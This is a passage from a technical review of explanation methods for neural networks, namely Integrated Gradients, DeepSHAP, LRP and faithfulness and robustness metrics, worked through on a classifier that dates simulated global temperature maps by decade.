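| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

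The comparison with 1850–1880 shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. The Arctic and Antarctic contribute little, although they warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide to global warming. In the comparison with 2025, neither method highlights that year's strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, which suggests that the network has learned to ignore such swings.

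Mamalakis and colleagues found the two methods "almost identical" at every reference. They judged this from the maps and give no correlation or other measure of agreement. They think the small network and the nearly linear task probably explain the agreement, which fits the previous section's result that the methods coincide for linear models. Higgs and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values gave similar answers for the Lorenz-63 system when both used the mean state as the reference. They caution that the two can diverge where inputs interact strongly. The experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues covers one map and one network, so it is weak evidence that the methods would agree on the decade classifier. It is much better evidence that the reference matters, since completeness alone forces the four totals to differ.

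Mamalakis and colleagues think several references are less necessary for classifiers because the classes themselves supply the alternatives. In their view, a single reference should be enough if it carries no information and the network gives every class the same probability for it. That seems right for a classifier that separates cats from dogs, but doubtful for one that predicts decades. Warming speeds up in the high-emissions scenario, so the simulated climate passes its long-term average somewhat after 2000, the midpoint of the simulations. The network may therefore assign the all-zero map to the early twenty-first century with some confidence. One forward pass on the all-zero map would show whether it does.

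If the logit for a decade such as the 2010s is already high at the reference, the attributions for a real map from that decade will add up to very little, however strong the evidence in the map. Decades also have an order, so explaining why the network chose the 2060s over the 1920s requires a different comparison from explaining why it chose the 2060s over the 2050s. The advice for regression, to pick the reference that fits the question, is the better guide here.

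### Points that match the reference

Each method multiplies a grid point's distance from the reference by a slope or multiplier, so a point close to its reference value gets almost no attribution. For example, a point with a slope of 5 and a distance of 0.02 gets an attribution of 0.1, while a point with a slope of 0.5 and a distance of 2 gets 1, even though the network is ten times as sensitive to the first point.

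This probably explains the oddest contrast in the experiment of Mamalakis and colleagues, where the Himalayas matter a great deal when the reference is 1850–1880 and hardly at all when it is zero. The inputs appear to be in plain degrees Celsius, so the all-zero reference is a planet at 0 °C everywhere. Annual temperatures in the high Himalayas are close to that, whereas the tropics are some 25 °C above it. Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the tropical attributions as a sign that the network has learned how stored heat keeps the planet above 0 °C, but the distance from zero would produce much the same map in a network that had not learned this.

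With standardised maps, the neglected points are those near their long-term average. Bommer and colleagues regard this as a possible loss of information, while Higgs and colleagues, as described earlier, think such points deserve little credit. A toy score for a middle decade shows what is at stake. Let

f(x) = 1 − |x|,

so that the score is highest when the temperature is exactly average. At x = 0, an all-zero reference gives an attribution of 0, because input and reference are the same. Now use a background set of two maps, one with x = −1 and one with x = 1. The score is 0 for both, so each comparison gives an attribution of 1, and so does their average. The background set credits the temperature for being average, even though the mean of the two references is also zero.

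For maps from the middle of the simulated period, this is a good reason to prefer a background set, because switching to another single reference only changes which areas are blank. For example, if the reference is the 1920–1949 mean, a patch of the North Atlantic that is as warm in 2068 as it was in that period gets no attribution, even if the network relies on the lack of warming there.

### When a setting looks like a method

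Two methods can give different attributions only because they use different references. Take example A from the previous section, f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), at the input (2, 1). Integrated Gradients with the reference (0, 0) gives (4/3, 2/3), while DeepSHAP with the reference (1, 0) gives (1, 1). Integrated Gradients with the reference (1, 0) also gives (1, 1), so the whole difference comes from the reference and doesn't show that Integrated Gradients gives more weight to the first input than DeepSHAP does.

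This mistake is easy to make because an Integrated Gradients routine normally takes one reference, whereas the DeepSHAP routine in the Captum library expects at least two, according to *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for the DNA analysis package tangermeme. The tutorial works around this by passing in 20 copies of the same reference. Input times gradient and the usual forms of LRP have a built-in zero reference, so a comparison that includes them should use zero for the other methods too.

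Bommer and colleagues used the same references, 100 all-zero maps, for both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which makes the comparison fair. They do not mention that this should make their DeepSHAP equivalent to DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference, since DeepSHAP reduces to DeepLIFT when every reference is the same map.

This is an inference from the formula, and the code could in principle do something else. In SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, which computes DeepSHAP for TensorFlow networks, the last step multiplies each reference's multipliers by the input minus that reference and takes the mean, so identical references must give the same result as one. According to the file, the code doesn't use the RevealCancel rule, which leaves Rescale for the ReLUs. Captum also averages over pairs of input and reference. However, Bommer and colleagues report using a different library, iNNvestigate, for all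 their methods except two that add noise to the network's weights. The inference holds for any code that averages over references, but it is unconfirmed for the code they ran.

If this is right, their results for DeepSHAP are evidence about DeepLIFT, not about how DeepSHAP performs with a background set of real maps, which is how its developers meant people to use it.

### Logit, probability or year

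The user also has to choose which output to explain, such as a logit or a probability. The classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all decades. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so evidence that favours all decades equally affects the logits but not the probabilities.

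Suppose there are only two decades, the 2060s and the 2070s, with equal logits at the reference. Warmth in the Southern Ocean raises both logits by 2, and cold in the North Atlantic raises only the 2060s logit, by 1. The attributions for the 2060s logit are then 2 for the Southern Ocean and 1 for the North Atlantic. The probability of the 2060s depends only on the gap between the logits, and it rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole 0.23 increase to the North Atlantic and none to the Southern Ocean, as exact Shapley values would.

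DeepSHAP can reverse this. For numerical stability, the softmax rule in SHAP's code first subtracts the largest logit of each map. Here the 2060s logit is the largest, so it becomes 0 for both the map and the reference. All the change then seems to come from the 2070s logit, which goes from 0 to −1. Only the Southern Ocean affects that logit, so it receives the entire 0.23. The attributions still add up correctly, so a completeness check would not reveal the problem.

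Logits avoid this problem, and they also do not flatten out as probabilities do when a prediction is confident. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For a confident prediction, input times gradient on the probability will therefore be close to zero everywhere, and Integrated Gradients may need more steps to sample the part of the line where the probability rises. To find out why the network scored the 2060s above the 2070s, the user can explain the difference between the two logits. In the example, every method then gives 1 to the North Atlantic and 0 to the Southern Ocean.

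The estimated year is also a possible output, and it conveniently gives attributions in years. If the network's estimate is 2012 for the reference and 2068 for the map, the attributions add up to 56 years. But the estimate is a weighted average of probabilities, so DeepSHAP still has to pass through the softmax. Bommer and colleagues define the network's output as the vector of probabilities and don't say whether they removed the softmax before computing attributions, which anyone trying to reproduce their maps would need to know.

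### How many steps and which background maps

For Integrated Gradients, the right number of steps depends on the reference as well as the network. A more distant reference gives a longer line, which usually crosses more points where a ReLU switches on or off. The error also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. In example A, 20 steps gave a total of 2.1 instead of 2 when the gradient was taken at the end of each step. Taking it at the middle gives 1.95, which halves the error without extra gradient evaluations. Captum also offers Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and works best when the gradient changes smoothly. The gradients of ReLU networks jump, so this method may not need fewer steps.

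For DeepSHAP, the SHAP documentation recommends 100 or 1,000 random background maps and advises against using the whole training set. The error in the classifier's estimated average output shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of maps, so going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and removes about two-thirds of the error. Yuan (2022) notes that published studies have used other sizes. With a small set, the attributions vary from one draw to the next. A large set reduces this variation, but if its maps come from the wrong years, the attributions will still be measured against the wrong reference.

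For the decade classifier, a random draw of 100 maps contains about six from each decade. It is better to fix the number per decade, and to draw only from the training members so that the test members stay unused. A set containing only maps from the 2050s shows what separates 2068 from the decade before. A set of 2068 maps from other members contains the same greenhouse warming as the map being explained, so the attributions mostly show how this member's weather shifted the prediction.

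An early-century mean also needs enough maps to average out the weather. Mamalakis and colleagues averaged 1850–1880 over a single run, which leaves some of that run's weather in the reference. If the years were independent, averaging 31 of them would reduce the weather to about 18% of its size in a single year. The decade classifier's 32 training and validation members have 960 maps for 1920–1949, enough to reduce it to about 3%. The reanalysis has only 30 maps for the same period, so a reference built from observations will be noisier.

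### Scaling and signs

Bommer and colleagues rescale their attribution maps before both testing and displaying them. They divide the positive values by the largest positive value and the negative values by the size of the most negative one, so attributions of 4, 1 and −0.5 become 1, 0.25 and −1. The weak negative value now looks as strong as the largest positive one, and the total has fallen from 4.5 to 0.25. Dividing everything by the largest absolute value, 4, gives 1, 0.25 and −0.125, which keeps the proportions. Both methods change the total, so the user should record it before rescaling.

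Software settings can also change signs. Captum has an option that returns DeepLIFT's multipliers without multiplying them by the input's difference from the reference. For a grid point 2 standard deviations colder than the reference, a multiplier of 1 corresponds to an attribution of −2. A user who compared multipliers with attributions would see opposite signs at every point colder than the reference and might mistake this for a disagreement between methods. Taking absolute values would hide this mismatch, but also any real disagreement about sign.

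### Checking that the attributions add up

The completeness error catches many mistakes in these settings. It is the sum of the attributions minus the difference they should add up to:

δ = Σᵢ aᵢ − [f(x) − f(x′)],

where aᵢ is the attribution of grid point i. Suppose the logit for the 2060s is 5.2 for the 2068 map and −0.8 for the reference, a difference of 6. If Integrated Gradients with 50 steps gives attributions that add up to 5.88, then δ = −0.12, or 2% of the difference. A reasonable tolerance is 1%, so the user should increase the number of steps. If 200 steps give 5.97, the error is 0.5% and the map passes. When the two outputs are nearly equal, a percentage becomes meaningless, and an absolute limit such as 0.01 logits works better.

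SHAP's code applies the same absolute limit to every DeepSHAP explanation and stops if the error reaches 0.01. That is strict for a logit difference of 6 but very loose for a probability that changes by 0.02. DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP attributions should add up to their totals except for rounding error, so a tolerance of 0.001 logits is already generous. In the tangermeme tutorial, correct DeepSHAP attributions for a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA missed their totals by about 0.0000002 at most. For another output of the same network, the software treated a nonlinear operation as linear, and the errors ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. In the decade classifier, the softmax and the convolutional network's max-pooling would be the operations to suspect.

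GradientSHAP's error should shrink as the number of draws grows, so a fixed tolerance does not suit it. If the error levels off at a nonzero value, either the noise added to the input is too large or the code has a bug.

The check has to come before any rescaling. In the tangermeme tutorial, Captum reported errors of 2.3 to 3.8 for correct attributions because it ran the check after a correction specific to DNA data. Without the correction, the errors fell to rounding level. With a background set, the check should cover each reference separately, since errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average. A low error doesn't mean that the reference suits the question, since all four references in the global temperature experiment would pass with exact arithmetic.

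## Testing faithfulness by altering the input

The completeness check tests only the total, so a map with the attributions of the North Atlantic and the Arctic swapped would still pass. Faithfulness tests check for such errors by masking part of the input, rerunning the network, and comparing the change in output with the attributions of the masked part. These tests don't require the correct attributions to be known in advance, but the values chosen to replace the masked ones can change which method scores best.

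### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test masks the points with the highest attributions first, then the next highest, and so on, and records the output after each step. If the attributions are faithful, the output should fall quickly. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, define the score as the average output over L steps:

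Deletion = (1/L) · Σₖ f(x without its k highest-attributed points), for k = 1, …, L.

Deletion masks the most relevant points first, and its score is the area under the curve of outputs, so lower is better. A variant masks the least relevant points first, so higher is better. Insertion starts from a fully masked map and restores the highest-attributed points first. The output should rise quickly, so higher is better here too.

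Take a toy map with four regions, where the logit for the 2060s is the sum of each region's temperature times its slope:

| Region | Temperature | Slope | Attribution (zero reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Southern Ocean | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Southeast Asia | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Arctic | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The logit is 10. Masking the regions with zeros in order of attribution lowers it to 6, 3, 1 and 0, so the deletion score, which is the mean of these four values, is 2.5. A random order would average 3.75. Ranking the regions by slope puts the Arctic first and the North Atlantic last, which lowers the logit to 9, 6, 4 and 0 and gives a score of 4.75. The slopes are correct as sensitivities, but they rank the regions' contributions worse than a random order would on average. The insertion test, where higher is better, also favors the attributions, with a score of 7.5 against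 5.25 for the slopes.

Both curves depend only on the order of the attributions, so a map with an attribution of 100 instead of 4 for the North Atlantic would get the same scores.

### Comparing attributions with changes in the output

Faithfulness correlation uses the values as well as the order. It picks a random set S of points, adds up their attributions, masks them, and records how far the output drops. After many random sets, it computes the Pearson correlation between the two quantities:

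FC = corr( Σ aᵢ over the points i in S, f(x) − f(x with S masked) ).

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, is the same calculation for sets of a fixed size n. Ideally, the attributions of any n features sum exactly to the drop from masking them. When the n features cover the whole map and the masking values equal the reference input, this ideal is the same as completeness.

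The toy map has six pairs of regions, so Sensitivity-2 can use them all:

| Masked pair | Drop in the logit | Sum of attributions | Sum of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic, Southern Ocean | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| North Atlantic, Southeast Asia | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| North Atlantic, Arctic | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Southern Ocean, Southeast Asia | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Southern Ocean, Arctic | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Southeast Asia, Arctic | 3 | 3 | 5 |

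The attributions have a correlation of 1 with the drops, and the slopes have a correlation of −0.78.

Infidelity extends the idea to changes other than masking, such as adding noise. It subtracts a random change I from the map and measures the squared error of the predicted drop:

Infidelity = E[ (β · Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

where β is the scaling factor that makes the prediction fit best. Zero is perfect. Gevaert and colleagues estimate the average from 1,000 random changes, either noise over the whole image or the removal of square patches.

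This formula needs a score per unit of change, so a user has to divide each attribution by the point's difference from the reference before applying it. In the toy map, for example, masking the North Atlantic means subtracting −2 there, and the logit drops by 4. The slope of −2 predicts this correctly, since −2 × −2 = 4, but the undivided attribution of 4 gives −2 × 4 = −8. Without the division, plain gradients can score better than attributions only because the units differ.

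### Masked maps are unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the network never saw a masked map in training, so its output for one may be arbitrary. A drop in the logit might come from the strangeness of the masked map rather than the loss of evidence. Masking evidence can even raise the output. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, covered part of the farmland in a satellite image with a black rectangle, and their network's certainty that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

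In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the replacement matters by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on a photograph classifier, using replacements that included zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion depended heavily on the replacement. The ranking by insertion was much more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from a fully masked image, and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, so methods score best by making the image look normal again in the fewest steps.

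The problem also occurs in simple networks. Picard and colleagues prove that for a linear model, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, among others, get the best deletion score when points are masked with zeros, while the plain gradient gets it when uniform noise is added. Setting a point to zero changes the output by its slope times its temperature, whereas adding noise changes it by the slope times the noise, whatever the temperature, so importance means something different under each replacement.

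For choosing a method, the comparison by Picard and colleagues is the relevant one, although Gevaert and colleagues seem to contradict it. On ImageNet photographs, Gevaert and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between deletion scores with constant and random replacements, and they concluded that testing several replacements is mostly redundant. But they computed that correlation across images, separately for each method, and then averaged. A photograph whose evidence is easy to destroy will have a low score under any replacement, so the correlation can be high even if the order of the methods changes.

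A good replacement would remove the information and keep the input realistic. None of the standard replacements Picard and colleagues tested did both. They propose generating an image that leaves the network's last hidden layer inactive, which improves the trade-off but makes the test specific to one network.

### Filling in, blurring and removing regions

Blurring replaces a masked point with the average of its neighbourhood. This avoids sharp edges, but Gevaert and colleagues note that it may leave much of the information in place.

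Another approach is to remove whole regions. IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) divides the image into segments, ranks them by average attribution, and deletes them one by one. Gevaert and colleagues used about 100 segments per image. They also built a version of Sensitivity-n that masks random sets of segments, and on large images its scores had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio than the original's. However, neither test measures whether the attributions are right within a segment.

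ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, fills in the masked points so that the network can't easily tell where they were. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, assume that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

missing value = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours).

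Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, noisy linear imputation solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The original network classifies the filled-in image.

Bommer and colleagues score the result by whether the predicted decade survives. For each percentage p from 1 to 50, they replace the p% of points with the highest attributions and compute

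ROAD(p) = (number of maps whose predicted decade stays the same) / N,

with N = 50 maps. The final score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Because the test counts only changes of class, a slip from the 2060s to the 2050s counts as much as a slip to the 1920s. A map from 2060 may also flip sooner than one from 2065, simply because it is nearer the edge of its decade.

Rong and colleagues checked ROAD with eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they replaced removed pixels with a constant, the ranking of methods from removing the most relevant pixels first had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the ranking from removing the least relevant first. When they also retrained the network, one method ranked worst in one order and best in the other. Noisy linear imputation raised the correlation to 0.58, which is a real improvement,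 although the two tests could agree and still share a bias.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for Remove and Retrain, answers the objection more directly. It has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test map.
2. Mask the highest-attributed points in each map, say the top 30%.
3. Train a new network on the masked training maps.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test maps.

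A larger loss of accuracy is better. The new network has seen masked maps, so they no longer surprise it.

ROAR trains a new network after masking the features that an attribution map ranks highest. Gevaert and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because it tests which features are informative in the data, not which ones the original network used. For example, two regions might always warm together while the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution map would then attribute the prediction entirely to the first region. After that region is masked, the new network learns to use the second, so accuracy hardly falls and ROAR would give the correct map a poor score.

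The new network can also learn from the shape of the mask. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it classified almost 80% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85% for the network with the full images. The masked regions could also reveal the decade in the decade classifier's data, if attribution maps from the 1920s highlight different places from those of the 2060s.

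Retraining may not add much once the fill is hard to detect. With noisy linear imputation, Rong and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between the results with and without retraining, for the two orders of removal. Skipping retraining cut the computing time by about 99%.

ROAD and ROAR share another bias, however. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, across three image data sets. Many of the improvements were small. Smoother maps get better scores because the pixels they mark for removal are clustered, and removing a solid block hides more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks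 were still 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate after a single random block of the same size was removed.

A bias toward smooth maps is not entirely a drawback for somebody who wants to know which regions mattered, but it means that a better ROAD or ROAR score is not enough to show that a method describes the network more accurately. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's masks are alongside its score.

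As a compromise, *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network on masked inputs so that they fall within its training distribution. The paper leaves fine-tuning with limited training data, the case that matters for climate maps, to future work.

### What changes with temperature maps

Neighbouring grid points have nearly the same temperature, so removing one removes very little information. The warmth of the Southern Ocean is spread over hundreds of points, and the rest still show it after one is removed. In the convolutional network, max-pooling may completely hide the loss of a single point.

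Bommer and colleagues measured faithfulness correlation by masking random sets of 40 of the 13,680 grid points, or 0.3% of the map, with 50 sets per map. If the attributions add up to 6 logits, 40 random points account for about 0.02 logits on average. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a benchmark on photographs, masks about 5% of the features at a time, which would be 684 grid points here.

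Such small sets probably favour input times gradient over DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients. (This and the other consequences below are inferences from the settings, not results that Bommer and colleagues report.) Changing 40 scattered points barely moves the input to any hidden unit, so few ReLUs switch on or off and the network behaves almost like a linear model around the actual map. The drop in output is then close to the sum of each point's slope times its change, and input times gradient uses exactly those slopes. DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on how the network behaves further away, between the map and the reference, which this test hardly measures. They could score lower even if they correctly attribute the difference in output between the map and the reference.

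A second concern is the masking values, which Bommer and colleagues drew uniformly from 0 to 1, although the data were standardised to an average of 0. The replacements average 0.5, so masking warms the points by an average of half a standard deviation over the whole data set. It warms most maps from the 1920s but cools most maps from the 2070s. Masking therefore adds evidence for a somewhat warmer than average climate, probably that of the early or middle twenty-first century, more than it removes evidence.

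In the toy map, replacing each region with 0.5 instead of 0 lowers the correlation for the correct attributions from 1 to 0.94. The Arctic, at 0.25, gets warmer when masked, so the logit rises by 1 even though the Arctic's attribution is positive. Random replacement values lower the correlation further. Suppose a linear network has slopes that average zero and are unrelated to the temperatures, and a map's temperatures have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Perfect zero-reference attributions would then have an expected correlation of about 0.87, and plain gradients about −0.43. On a late map, where most points are warmer than the masking values, the correlation for gradients would turn positive. This fits Bommer and colleagues' explanation for the negative scores of gradient-type methods, which is that the effect of masking depends on the gap between a point's value and its replacement.

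Bommer and colleagues list the same 0-to-1 values for ROAD, but these presumably had no effect, since noisy linear imputation computes its own replacements. ROAD has a different problem with temperature maps. If the highest-attributed points are scattered, ROAD restores them almost perfectly from their neighbours, and the map looks as warm as before. If the points form a solid patch, ROAD fills it from the edge inwards. This works rather well for the cooling patch in the North Atlantic, because it produces a plausible map without the patch. But for broad warming, the filled-in values will be about as warm as the originals. ROAD can therefore test the contribution of local contrasts much better than that of the global trend.

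The imputation also assumes an evenly spaced grid. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) limits ROAD to images because ROAD relies on the properties of images. Temperature maps share the most important property, that neighbouring points have similar values, but their points are unevenly spaced. At 80° north, neighbouring points are about 50 km apart from east to west and about 210 km apart from north to south, but the formula gives neighbours in both directions the same weight.

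Retraining such a small network would take little compute, but it would be uninformative. Greenhouse warming affects most of the globe, so a new network could date a map from the remaining points.

Masking blocks seems more promising. Blocks of 12 by 12 points would divide the map into about 96 regions, close to the number Gevaert and colleagues used. The masked values should be replaced with those of the reference input used for the attributions, so that the test and the attributions measure the same comparison. With an all-zero reference, the test still can't assess points near their long-term average, because masking barely changes them. Replacing blocks with blocks from real background maps would test these points, but would create visible seams at the edges.

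### How reliable the tests are

Klotz, Burgert and Demir tested the metrics used to evaluate explanations. They trained networks to recognise types of land cover in three sets of satellite images and explained the predictions with five methods, including DeepLIFT and LRP. They then applied ten metrics, two of which, IROF and Faithfulness Estimate, measure faithfulness. Faithfulness Estimate correlates attributions with the drop in output when the highest-attributed pixels are removed.

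Each metric was tested by adding noise to the images or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, a reliable metric's scores and its ranking of the methods should stay about the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should change and get worse. Averaging the results for these criteria over 512 images gave each metric a reliability between 0 and 1.

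IROF scored 0.60 and Faithfulness Estimate 0.56, while the best metric, which measures robustness, scored 0.79. The two faithfulness metrics did especially badly at giving worse scores after disruptive noise. On that criterion, Faithfulness Estimate scored 0.28 and IROF 0.01 on the largest data set. Klotz and colleagues blame redundancy, since a forest or a field often fills most of an image and the network still recognises it after losing the most important pixels. Temperature maps have the same redundancy, so these results are more relevant to the decade classifier than results from photographs of single objects.

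Klotz and colleagues also varied the settings of IROF on that data set:

| Replacement | Order of removal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | Least relevant first | 0.75 |
| Mean value | Most relevant first | 0.64 |
| Black | Most relevant first | 0.61 |
| Uniform random values | Most relevant first | 0.58 |

Klotz and colleagues advise using faithfulness metrics cautiously, removing the least relevant features first and replacing them with the mean. Bommer and colleagues instead recommend uniform values for standardised weather data because these most resemble noise. Neither study tested both options on temperature maps, but Klotz and colleagues did measure the difference. Uniform values from the 0-to-1 range also have the warming problem described above, so the mean, which is zero on standardised maps, looks like the better default. Changing the order of removal helped more than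 changing the replacement did.

Some recent papers use several replacements to avoid relying on just one. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean and blurred replacements, while *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates each method with two. Separate scores are more useful than an average because they show whether the best-scoring method depends on the replacement.

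The second of these papers also introduces attribution maps optimised for the insertion and deletion curves. Because the maps were optimised for those curves, a good score on them is weak evidence for the method. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps for the insertion curve and then examines the network's hidden computation. It takes a high insertion score to show only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along the tested sequence of masks. The network may compute that prediction differently than it does on the full image.

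The reliability scores are also limited because, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, a metric can behave consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Robustness metrics were the most reliable in their study, yet on one of these metrics, maps of random numbers scored better than all five attribution methods for two of the three data sets.

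## Testing robustness, dependence on the model, and concentration

If random numbers can beat attribution methods on a test, a good score on that test does not mean the attributions are right, though the score may still be useful. Besides faithfulness, researchers test whether an attribution map stays similar when the input changes slightly, whether it changes when the network or the explained class changes, how concentrated it is, and whether it highlights a region they expected to matter.

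The free Python library Quantus has tests for all of these properties, and Bommer and colleagues used it for their comparison. Captum, another free Python library, has only the infidelity and maximum sensitivity tests.

### The random explanation and the skill score

The raw scores have different scales. Some tests have a perfect score of 1, while others have a perfect score of 0 and no upper limit. To make them comparable, Bommer and colleagues also run each test on a random explanation, a map of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then borrow the skill score from weather forecasting, where it compares a forecast with a simple reference forecast:

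skill = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score).

For metrics where a perfect score is 0, the skill formula simplifies to 1 − score / random score. If a method scores 0.2 and the random explanation scores 2.0, the skill is 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.9. For metrics where a perfect score is 1, if a method scores 0.5 and the random explanation scores 0.2, the skill is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. A skill of 0 means the method does no better than random numbers, and a negative skill means it does worse.

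How impressive a skill score is depends on how badly the random explanation does, and on some tests it does very badly. A skill of 0.9 on one test is therefore not necessarily more impressive than 0.375 on another.

### Robustness

A robustness test adds a little noise δ to the temperature map x, computes the attributions again and measures how far they have moved. Let A(x) be the attribution map for x, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The three usual measures use several random draws of δ:

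Local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

Average sensitivity = average value of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ / ‖x‖

Maximum sensitivity = largest value of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖

A perfect score on all three measures is zero. Bommer and colleagues used the local Lipschitz estimate and average sensitivity, with ten noise draws per map and a standard deviation of 0.1 at each grid point. Over 13,680 points, every draw has almost the same length, about 0.1 × √13,680 ≈ 11.7. The largest of ten values is also likely to be close to their average, so the two measures probably give nearly the same information here.

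Ten draws will not find the worst case. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which keeps recombining the most damaging changes it has found. On photographs of faces, with 500,000 samples each, random sampling gave a local Lipschitz estimate of 3.6 and the genetic algorithm gave 65.6. For maximum sensitivity, the figures were 11 and 192. An attacker might look for such changes, but they are unlikely to occur in a climate simulation, so average sensitivity seems more useful for temperature maps.

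Adding independent noise at each grid point also imitates weather poorly, because weather warms or cools whole regions at once. It therefore does not test whether a method is robust to the differences between ensemble members, which is the robustness Bommer and colleagues wanted.

Robustness tests rerun the attribution method on noisy inputs, so a finished attribution map is not enough, as Gevaert and colleagues point out. For Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, testing ten noisy copies of an input adds 500 passes to the original 50. GradientSHAP samples at random, so two runs differ even on the same input. Unless both runs use the same random draws, the test will count this sampling error as a lack of robustness.

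A map that assigns 1 to every grid point for every input is perfectly robust but explains nothing, and correct attributions sometimes have to change when the input does. For example, with a zero reference, the correct attributions for the one-input networks f(x) = x and f(x) = 10x are x and 10x, so their local Lipschitz estimates are 1 and 10. Both attributions are equally accurate, and the second estimate is higher only because the network is steeper. More generally, for any method that satisfies completeness, if noise raises a logit by 3, the sum of the attributions must also rise by 3.

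The robustness score therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the attribution method. Huang and colleagues retrained their face classifier on inputs altered to mislead it. This raised the worst correlation they could find between attribution maps before and after a small input change from 0.08 to 0.55, but reduced the classifier's accuracy somewhat. They also searched for cases where the prediction changes but the attributions do not, a failure that a robustness test would count as a success. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they found small input changes that altered the predicted digit but left the new attribution map with an average correlation of 0.93 with the old one.

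The skill score makes the methods look even more robust. Bommer and colleagues redraw the random explanation every time the test recomputes the attributions, so it changes completely at each step. Two such random maps are about √(13,680/6) ≈ 48 apart. An attribution map that moves by 4.8 gets a skill of 0.90, and one that moves half as far gets 0.95. A small difference in skill near 1 can therefore mean one method is twice as stable as another.

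Nearly any method will score high against this comparison, partly because the random explanation contains such large numbers. Suppose an attribution map, once rescaled to run from −1 to 1, has a root-mean-square value of 0.1, because a few points stand out and most are near zero. If noise replaced it with an entirely unrelated map of the same kind, the two would be only about 17 apart. The method would get a skill of about 0.65 for attributions that did not survive the noise at all. (This follows from the formula and is not a case that Bommer and colleagues report.)

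Robustness also does not depend much on whether the network has learned anything. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the maximum sensitivity of Integrated Gradients on a photograph classifier. It was 0.29 for the trained network and 0.32 after they replaced all the learned weights with random ones.

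### Randomising the network's weights

The parameter randomisation test checks whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
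4. Correlate each new map with the original and average over the L layers.

The score is

(1/L) · Σₗ corr(A(x) for the trained network, A(x) after randomising down to layer l),

and 0 is perfect. Labe and Barnes's network, with two hidden layers, has only three sets of weights to randomise.

The type of correlation and the order of the layers both matter, but Bommer and colleagues are unclear about both. Their formula uses Spearman's rank correlation, but their settings list Pearson's. They describe working from the output layer to the input, but list the order as "bottom_up", which normally means the reverse.

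A related test randomises the data. The user shuffles the decade labels, trains a new network until it memorises them, and compares its attribution maps with those of the original network. Because the new network has learned no real connection between temperature and date, its maps should differ from the original's.

### The dispute over the sanity checks

Both tests come from a group at Google Brain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported in an early version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that networks with random weights gave explanations much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped to invent Integrated Gradients, pointed out in *A Note about* (2018) that the comparison had ignored the signs of the attributions, and that Integrated Gradients passed when the signs were kept.

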